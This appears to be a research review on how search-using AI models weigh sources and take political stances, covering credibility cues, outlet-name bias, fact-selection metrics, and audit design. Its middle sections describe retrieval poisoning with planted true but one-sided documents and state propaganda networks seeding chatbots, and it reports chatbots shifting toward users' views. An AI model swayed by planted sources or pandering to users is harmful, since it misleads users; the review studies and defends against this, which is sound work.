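The experiment paired each paragraph with at least five opposing paragraphs and tested each pair in both orders. If a paragraph in favour of nuclear power is paired with five opposing paragraphs and the model answers yes in seven of the ten comparisons, the paragraph's win rate is 0.7.

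Paragraphs that closely matched the question tended to win, except with GPT-4, where Wan and colleagues found no strong link. Readability made no difference. The researchers then edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with a harmless edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. An opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. The researchers concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored the signs of credibility that people look for.

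That conclusion is a little harsh. A model isn't obviously wrong to give no extra weight to references it can't check. One of the relevance edits also added a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious, so it tested clarity as well as relevance. Some of the conflicts were not real disagreements. For example, when the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one paragraph described species that do and the other described American species, so it was sensible to choose the paragraph that fit the question better.

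When Wan and colleagues had models rate single paragraphs for convincingness, the ratings had little relation to the win rates, so asking a model how it judges evidence may be unreliable.

### Newer models respond to signs of rigour

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that a description of methods can make a source much more influential. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key test, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers measured its influence as

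influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the lone source's figure and c is the average of the others. If the lone source says 49% and the others average 82%, an estimate of 82% gives 0 and an estimate of 49% gives 1.

A claim with no support had almost no influence, nor did a claim with technical jargon from the wrong field. A plausible description of methods moved the estimate most of the way toward the lone source's figure. Adding statistics increased the influence, even when the statistics were impossible. One message included a margin of error only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be about 3.5 points. When asked to review that message on its own, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the figure suspicious in its reasoning but still planned an estimate of 52%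 to 55%.

The researchers also tried a checklist that named the statistical flaws to look for. The table shows the lone source's influence with and without the checklist.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
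| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, which is encouraging, and in GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28. Pradhan and Goley describe the result less favourably, as blanket scepticism, because the three models that relied much less on impossible statistics (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4) also relied less on valid ones. Few users could write such a checklist, since it requires knowing the flaw in advance.

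These results revise the 2024 findings but don't directly contradict them. The models are newer, but the task also changed from choosing yes or no to estimating a number, and the cue changed from a list of references to a described method. The finding suggests that a campaign group's forecast of nuclear power costs could gain influence from a methods section and a precise margin of error, whether or not the numbers make sense.

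### Attaching, hiding and swapping outlet names

Wan's paragraphs did not include their publishers' names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied source names, using 12 models from six providers. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and several small open models, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

In the controlled test, the researchers generated pairs of news stories with the same content in different words. They labelled each story with a real outlet and asked which one better met journalistic standards. The outlets were 20 each from the left, the right and the centre, and the researchers balanced the order of the stories. For each outlet they calculated

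preference = times the model chose the outlet / all the outlet's comparisons

If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50%. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the standard deviation of the scores was 18 percentage points, so an outlet typically scored about 18 points above or below 50%. The standard deviation was 21 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4 for a small DeepSeek model. GPT-4.1 Mini's preference was stronger when the researchers removed the stories and asked the models to rank the outlets directly. Its standard deviation rose to 29 points, which is about the highest possible and means the model followed a nearly fixed ranking.

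The second test used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups left, centre and right coverage of the same story. The model chose one of three articles to publish. Khan and colleagues hid the outlet names, showed them, or swapped them between two of the articles, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

When source names were shown, most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The names seem to have increased an existing skew against right-leaning articles, which the researchers describe as "further enhanced" by source preferences. This is one possible reason for the left lean that several citation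 audits found, though those audits tested different models.

An instruction to ignore preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article's quality did little to reduce source preferences, and in some cases it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In a shopping test, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised the rate at which it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Telling a model to compare each article's evidence might therefore work better than telling it not to be biased, but the study did not test this on news.

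In these tests, models chose which article to publish, not which side of an argument to take. Asking about "journalistic standards" also encourages a model to consider reputation. The same model might rely less on source names when it combines several articles to answer a user's question about nuclear power.

### Bias, or sensible use of reputation?

A reader who can't check a claim has good reason to consider who made it. Suppose two newspapers contradict each other about what a reactor cost, and exactly one is right. On such matters, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the first are

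(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 : 1

A model that sided with the first newspaper in 86% of such conflicts would be making good use of the source names. If two articles contain the same information, as in the controlled test, the reader loses nothing when the model chooses the more reputable outlet.

Some of the preferences fit this defence. When Khan and colleagues tested models on academic papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. A crude preference for famous names would not change so much with the subject.

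Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its account name on X. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers, while others favoured those with more. Models also judged an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or its age in years. A preference that depends so much on the form of a label can't closely reflect reliability, and an impostor could exploit it by using a convincing name.

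*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of four models including OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 2, attributed the same statements to people from different countries. It found that all four models agreed less when the supposed author was Chinese. The statements were identical, and nationality is a weaker guide to accuracy than an outlet's record, so this looks much more like prejudice than judgement.

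Models also favor some sources over others when none of them has a track record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, company or event, and attributed each fact to an invented source. They measured how much the source labels changed the probability that a model would choose one fact over the other. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They were also more likely to choose a fact if its label gave a higher newspaper circulation or more followers.

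The ranking is reasonable for a company's registered address, but less so for a dispute over nuclear waste between the government and the people living near the site. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes the more credible source.

Reputation also helps much more with facts than with values. A model can use newspapers' records to decide whose cost figures to believe, but not to decide how much risk future generations should bear for cheaper electricity today. A model that prefers one outlet's editorial on that question because the outlet reports accurately is applying reliability to a question it can't settle. Testing whether a preference is political would require outlets that are equally reliable but lean in different political directions. Khan and colleagues did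 not match outlets in this way, and they take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

### Which facts survive from balanced sources

A model can use all its sources and still choose its facts selectively. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoliFrameQA to measure this, a set of 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article from AllSides, in excerpts averaging 87 words. The researchers kept a question only if a model judged that each article alone could answer it.

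GPT-4o mini first answered each question three times, using one article at a time. Another model split those answers into about 71,400 atomic facts, statements that each make a single checkable claim. About 47,000 were shared by at least two sides. The rest appeared on one side only. Of these, 19,200 were neutral and 5,200 were "informationally biased", meaning that including or stressing them could sway a reader even if they are accurate. For example, all the human raters called "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" biased, while one in five said so of a statement that a man "had been demoted".

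The model under test then received all three articles and wrote one answer. The researchers scored it with three measures:

Coverage = neutral facts the answer includes / all neutral facts from the three sides

BiasRatio = biased facts the answer includes / all facts in the answer

SBias = one side's biased facts that the answer includes / all of that side's biased facts

Neutral facts include shared facts, each counted once. Suppose three articles on nuclear power supply 20 neutral facts, two biased facts from the left and two from the right. An answer contains ten of these facts, eight neutral and both biased facts from the right. Its Coverage is 8/20 = 0.40 and its BiasRatio is 2/10 = 0.20. Its SBias is 0 for the left and 1 for the right.

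| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.587 | 0.113 | 0.620 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |
| TxGemma-9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |

Lai and colleagues leave GPT-4o mini out of their rankings because it also wrote the answers that supplied the reference facts. All five models relayed roughly half to two-thirds of each side's biased facts, close to the rate for neutral facts, so they neither filtered out the biased facts nor clearly favored them.

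The paper's main evidence for the "selective amplification" in its title is that the four ranked models reproduced more of the right's biased facts than the centre's. The gaps are only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and every margin of error includes zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions, Qwen2's gap changed direction between runs, and DeepSeek's was negative in both new runs. The left-leaning facts show no consistent pattern either.

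Another weakness of the design is that every model received the left-leaning article first, the centrist one second and the right-leaning one last. If a model gives less attention to the middle of its input, it would underuse the centrist article's facts because of their position rather than their politics. Other experiments have found order effects, so shuffling the articles would have been a worthwhile precaution.

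Newer and larger models did no better. On a subset of 500 questions, Llama 3.1 70B had a BiasRatio of 0.120 and Qwen3-32B had 0.100, compared with 0.079 for the older Llama 2. Qwen3-32B reproduced more biased facts from the centre than from the left or the right, which again suggests no stable preference for the right. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so none is at the frontier of late 2026.

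### How far people agree on what is biased

All these scores depend on labels that people themselves disputed. Ten annotators judged 594 one-sided facts, with five people assigned to each. The researchers measured agreement by

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is how often two annotators agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. On the 430 facts that received five clear votes, κ was 0.46, which researchers conventionally call moderate. With two labels and C set at one half, this means that two annotators agreed about 73% of the time. But most votes were "not biased", so people voting at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 61% of the time. Using that figure for C reduces κ to 0.29.

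An automatic detector then labelled the one-sided facts in the full set. On facts kept out of its instructions, it agreed with the majority of annotators at a κ of 0.45, while a single annotator predicted the majority of the others at 0.35. The detector therefore matches the panel's overall view reasonably well, although the annotators disagreed among themselves. The number of facts labelled biased also depends on the threshold. The researchers counted 5,200 facts as biased because their estimated probability of bias was at least 0.30, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would have added 1,731 more, an increase of a third.

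People could therefore disagree about whether a tenth of an answer with a BiasRatio of 0.10 is biased. Comparisons between models are safer because the same labels apply to every model. The gap between Llama 2's 0.076 and DeepSeek's 0.109 is well outside the margin of error from sampling questions. Comparisons between left, centre and right are riskier because the detector may find one side's language more loaded than human readers do. The gaps are only a few points wide, so such a mistake could create a false political difference or hide a real one.

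### Why removing bias mostly removed content

Lai and colleagues tried four remedies, two that changed the prompt and two that retrained the model. One prompt explained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balance, while the other only asked for neutrality. The first training method built a separate reward model from pairs of more and less biased answers, then trained the original model to score well on it. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used the same kind of pairs to train the original model directly. The results come from the subset of 500 questions.

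| Remedy | Llama 2 Coverage | Llama 2 BiasRatio | Qwen2 Coverage | Qwen2 BiasRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| Explaining the labels | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.448 | 0.071 |
| Asking for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.428 | 0.067 |
| Reward model | 0.404 | 0.064 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.024 |

DPO cut BiasRatio by two-thirds or more, but it also removed about half of Llama 2's Coverage and more than half of Qwen2's. The researchers attribute this to answers that include far fewer facts. The training target makes such a result likely, because it favoured whichever answer repeated fewer biased facts and did not penalise leaving out useful information. The easiest way to meet that target is to report fewer facts of any kind.

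Shorter answers alone can't explain the fall in BiasRatio, though. An answer with 20 facts, two of them biased, has a ratio of 0.10. Removing half the facts at random would leave, on average, ten facts with one biased, which is the same ratio. The ratio falls only if shortening removes a larger share of the biased facts than of the others. That could happen if short answers keep to the main event and leave out the side details, where slant tends to appear.

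But then the share of each side's biased facts that the answers repeat should also fall, yet after DPO it rose for all three sides in both models. For Llama 2 and left-leaning articles, it rose from 0.512 to 0.574. It is hard to see how answers with fewer facts, and a much smaller proportion of biased ones, could repeat more of each side's biased facts. The averages weight questions differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a mismatch. DPO clearly reduced Coverage, but it is unclear whether it also reduced bias.

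The prompts had milder effects. Explaining the labels to Qwen2 was the only remedy that lowered the share of biased facts from all three sides, but the drops of two to five points were within the margin of error. It also lowered Coverage by nine points. Tests of remedies for one-sided answers therefore also need to measure how much information the answers still contain.

### What balanced documents can guarantee

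Supplying both sides ensures that the model receives the opposing evidence. This prevents the failure of GPT-5.6 Luna in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where the model's own queries kept the counter-evidence out of its results. The two sides may still have unequal influence, however. For example, a model might read one page for nuclear power and one against, and side with the supporting page 70% of the time because the supporting pages match the question more closely. If it always gives a verdict, its stance score will be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, even though its documents are balanced.

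A model's existing lean can also bias the stance it takes after reading documents. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, summarises earlier work by Su and colleagues, who tested models on hundreds of thousands of claims paired with evidence. The models were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that matched what they had already learned. A model trained on mostly anti-nuclear text could therefore read a balanced set of pages and still lean anti-nuclear.

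Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could overturn their models' preference for government sources. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, the average preference shifted by about 30 percentage points towards that user's claim, although the second copy added no evidence. Two users who shared a single table shifted it by only 6 points. Counting the documents on each side can therefore be misleading. If three pages in favour of a reactor all reprint one press release, while three pages against it report separate investigations, an equal count gives the press release too much weight.

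PoliFrameQA balances its articles by the leaning of their sources, so the stances in the articles may still be unbalanced. Balancing by stance would fix that, but it is appropriate only for questions where both sides have a reasonable case.

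## Tests with planted one-sided documents

Researchers who supply balanced documents control everything the model reads, but on the open web, or in an archive that many people can edit, other people supply the documents. Someone who can't change the model or its search tool may still be able to add pages to the collection it searches, and those pages can be accurate. Suppose an archive holds 30 documents on nuclear power, and an interested group adds seven more that each make a true point against it. The model would be more likely to read arguments against nuclear power.

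Security researchers call this kind of tampering poisoning, and in most of their earlier tests they planted false statements. Yang and colleagues instead planted true statements and measured the effect on stance.

### How far true documents moved the answers

The October 2026 experiment used 210 questions on 42 contested topics. A language model wrote short documents, about 66 words each, that argued for one side. The researchers added the supporting and opposing documents to separate copies of a collection of about 52,000 documents. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and judged that each was clearly one-sided and had sources that supported its claims.

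The researchers measured the planted share for each topic as

r = n / (N + n)

where n is the number of planted documents and N is the number of argumentative documents the collection already held on the topic. Adding seven documents to 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%, which was also the average share in the strongest test. The planted documents still made up less than 1% of the whole collection.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five documents the retriever ranked highest. The table shows its stance score, from −1 (against) to +1 (for).

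| Average planted share | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no planted documents, the average score was +0.043. At the lowest share of planted documents, the shift from supporting documents is small enough that it could be chance, but the steady growth in both directions as the share rises is convincing evidence of an effect. At the highest share, the average scores with supporting and opposing documents differ by 0.70. A single answer's score can change by at most two points, from against to for, so at least a third of the answers must have differed between the two conditions.

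The retriever added to the effect by selecting planted documents disproportionately often. They averaged 18.9% of a topic's argumentative documents but filled 35% of the five retrieval places when they supported the proposal and 28% when they opposed it.

At the 18.9% share, four other models also moved in the direction of the planted documents. The gap between the two conditions was 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.79 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and 0.41 for Gemma 4 31B.

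The prompt probably made these shifts larger than they would be in a chatbot. It required the models to use only the supplied documents, to answer directly and not to say the evidence was insufficient. A chatbot can search again, draw on its training or decline to give a verdict.

### Labelling, balancing and instructing

Yang and colleagues' defence works between the retriever and the model. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral on the question. A fixed rule then selects the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the rule draws on documents down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank. Finally, the model receives an added instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side, with a warning that its documents may be unbalanced.

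The researchers tested the parts separately at the two highest shares.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

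Balancing accounted for most of the defence's effect, since an instruction can't supply missing documents. Across all four shares and both directions, the full defence brought the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350. The reductions at the lowest share could be due to chance.

When the planted documents were supportive, the other four models still had a small lean of +0.045 to +0.063 after the defence. The planted documents may not be the cause, because Opus 4.8 scored about the same with nothing planted. The researchers did not test the other four models on the clean collection.

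The defence limits how many documents each side can have but doesn't remove the planted ones. When the planted documents were supportive, they still made up an average of 1.18 of the five documents the model read, down from 1.74. The rule normally allows only two supporting documents, so planted text probably supplied more than half of the supporting case. Whoever planted it would still choose many of the arguments the model read, even though they could no longer outnumber the other side.

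The rule also fails when a category is missing. The classifier found no neutral document in the top 50 on whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The rule used a third supporting document instead, and the model answered in favour. A category was missing in 10 of 420 cases, and it was always the neutral one. If there were no opposing document, the same rule could give the model four supporting documents and one neutral one.

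Labelling errors are more common. At least one of the five documents had the wrong label for 30.5% of questions in the supportive collection and 23.3% in the opposing one. In one case, two documents defended electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled them as opposing the machines, so the model received four documents supporting the machines, all planted, and none opposing them. On average, though, answers to questions with labelling errors were not detectably more biased under the full defence.

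### Why fact-checking and diversity ranking fall short

Fact-checking has nothing to correct when every planted statement is true. Ranking for variety seems a more promising remedy. A common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds a list by repeatedly adding the document d with the highest

score = λ · Sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(d, documents already chosen)

Sim measures similarity in content, and λ, here 0.5, sets the weight given to relevance relative to novelty. A page on the cost of reactors and a page on radioactive waste have different content, so MMR can choose both even though both oppose nuclear power.

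MMR still helped, and at the highest share it roughly halved the bias, from +0.373 to +0.197 and from −0.325 to −0.148. With supportive documents planted, it was not clearly worse than balancing alone. With opposing documents planted, balancing did better, even though MMR let through slightly fewer planted documents (0.90 per question compared with 0.99). The stance of the genuine documents therefore matters too. The comparison slightly favours balancing, which could choose from the top 50 results, while MMR had only the top 20.

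True documents can also mislead a model by answering a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such documents to the search results of three AI agents. For example, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture might find a true statement about the film the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of agent and test, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points and by as much as 17.3, though in one combination it rose by more than nine.

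The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. With this instruction, the model gave the neighbouring question's answer in 14.3% of runs instead of 20.7%, but the added documents still lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.0 without the instruction. These questions all had right answers. On nuclear power, a model would make a similar mistake if it treated the true cost of repairing an old reactor as the cost of building a new one.

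### Which publishers political answers rely on

Planting a document is easier on sites where anyone can publish. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) classified citations by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the cited site. In May 2026 they collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of American and Japanese political parties.

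Sites where people can publish freely, such as social platforms and self-owned websites, supplied 12.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. For GPT-5, the share was at most 0.1% in both countries. GPT-5 mostly cited the party's own website (67.2% of citations for American parties and 83.1% for Japanese ones). Claude's American citations came mainly from news outlets and other organisations with editorial processes. An outsider would struggle to alter a party's website, so citing these sites makes a system harder to influence with planted documents, but the sites are themselves one-sided.

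In the United States, GPT-5 cited parties' own websites less for the ruling party (10.3%) than for opposition parties (86.8%). Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that answers about ruling parties are more exposed to planted documents. However, the American ruling party was the Republican Party, while the opposition group combined the Democrats with three small parties. News outlets write less about small parties, so the difference may reflect party size more than whether a party is in power. Telling the models about the user's politics made almost no difference. The study planted no documents, so it measures exposure and not how often an attack would succeed.

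### State-linked sites and gaps in coverage

The best-known real attempt to fill the web with one side's material is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin content. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes the network's heavy use of machine translation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports the American Sunlight Project's warning that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

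Much of this material is false, so studies of it usually count false claims or citations instead of measuring stance. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends leading prompts, saying that some real users want confirmation of what they already believe.

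Later studies used different questions and measures:

- Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.
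- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers six chatbots with web search.
- The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Study | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | about 33% |
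| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin-linked false claims, mostly obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics about the war | Cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from the sanctioned group | Treated the claim as credible or open to debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | False claims spread by Russia, China and Iran | Did not fully correct the claim | about 25% |
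| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | about 70% |

Each study counted something different, so these figures don't form a trend. GDI's 70%, for example, includes answers in which Claude attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. NPR also checked ordinary search engines and found that their first pages of results left the false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

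Alyukov and colleagues argue that gaps in coverage, or "data voids", explain such results better than grooming does. If only one website discusses a claim, any search for it will find that website. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to narrow prompts, and none were to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. GDI's high figure, from topics chosen for their lack of coverage, fits this explanation. So does a working paper described by NPR, which found that AI tools were wrong more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful.

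An article in Lawfare argues that gaps in coverage and deliberate planting can also work together. If a network publishes on every topic, better sources will outrank it where coverage is good, and its pages will surface mainly in the gaps. The pattern Alyukov and colleagues found would therefore also fit successful flooding. They reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the topic, so it doesn't seem to target gaps. This is evidence about the network's aims, but a model that finds only its pages is affected whether or not the network targets gaps.

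The network may also matter less than openly state-run outlets. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to it in 300 answers. The wording of the question had a clearer effect. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a fixed view. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard found a case involving China, in which Copilot used an article from a network of 13 fake news sites, reportedly under the Chinese government's control, to support a false claim about a Taiwanese petition.

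Blocking known sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often as before (10 and 13 of 34). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites, though the sample is small. TildeOpen's developers remove the network from their training data, but a search tool could still return its pages.

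### Equal places for unequal evidence

Suppose a search on reactor safety returns 16 documents against a claim, two for it and two neutral. Yang and colleagues' rule gives the model both supporting documents but only two of the 16 opposing ones. If the opposing documents are independent studies and the supporting ones are press releases, this selection makes the evidence look evenly split when it is mostly against the claim.

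Chatbots sometimes treat opposing claims as evenly matched even when no rule requires it. Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network in some chatbot answers, and about a third of those answers presented the network's claims as part of a set of "conflicting reports". In the Demos study, models treated claims that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products as a legitimate part of the debate. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should instead emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support.

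Representing each side in proportion to its documents favours whoever publishes the most. A fixed quota avoids this, and it doesn't require anyone to identify planted documents or decide which side is right. It also helped when nothing was planted. GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of arguments in Opus 4.8's answers at 4.5 out of 5 with the full defence and 4.0 without it, and two human raters saw a smaller improvement in a sample of 50 pairs.

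The quota suits questions of value better than questions of fact. For a factual question, such as how many people an accident killed, the number and quality of independent sources should count. Many contested questions involve both value and fact, so a single quota for the whole answer is too crude.

Yang and colleagues' results can't show how much the quota might reduce accuracy on questions where the evidence strongly favours one side. They chose topics on which both sides have real arguments, and judged success by whether the average score approached zero. Factual accuracy ratings barely changed with the defence, but the raters checked each answer only against the documents supplied, so an answer could still have scored well if it faithfully reported documents that made the two sides look falsely balanced.

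## Designing a stance audit for a model that searches

Controlled experiments usually isolate one part of a search, so an auditor has to combine several of their methods to learn what position a deployed model takes and how much of that position comes from searching. Most recent stance audits can't show how much searching contributes, because they excluded search or didn't make clear whether it was on.

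### Whether recent audits used search

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. That makes sense for engineers who want to correct the model itself, but users receive the output of the whole system, including search.

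Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic gives the reasoning setting or system prompt for each model, but no search setting.

A Danish team tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the models' answers to a questionnaire for election candidates placed them at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats. But when advising invented voters, the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. A model's own answers therefore don't reliably predict which parties it will recommend.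 The researchers tested what the models had learned in training, which implies that search was off.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with five political outlooks and three tones of voice. These simulated users debated immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the user's view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The recommendations could differ because the chatbots searched differently for each user or because they recalled different outlets from their training. The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether search was turned on, so either explanation is possible.

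In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's account does not mention search.

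### How much the instructions can change

The Post's test also shows that an audit can easily measure the effects of its own instructions. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at the reading level of a 14-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions step by step. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

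| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| No special instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

With the Post's full instructions, the replication got results similar to the newspaper's. Those instructions asked for a 30-word answer, which leaves little room for a second side. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" may also have mattered, because "essay" suggests a piece that argues for one position, but the measured difference was within the margin of error.

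The last row depends on which questions count as fringe. The replication kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. The rule is reasonable, but judging by the percentages, it left only 19 of the original 30 questions. An auditor who uses such a rule should set it in advance and report the results with and without it.

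An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When other AI models checked the same answers for any preference, they rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's as leaning at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. An audit should report both a count of one-sided answers and a stance score, because they measure different things.

### Real questions from believable users

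An audit should use questions that people have asked. Jiang and colleagues drew theirs from a public collection of conversations with AI search systems. Donated chat histories would be better, because people who visit a testing platform may ask unusual questions. The auditor can remove personal details, group the questions by topic, and sample a set number from each group. The auditor should keep leading wording, since real users write that way, but label each question with the direction in which it leads. Judges then score every answer on a topic against one fixed statement.

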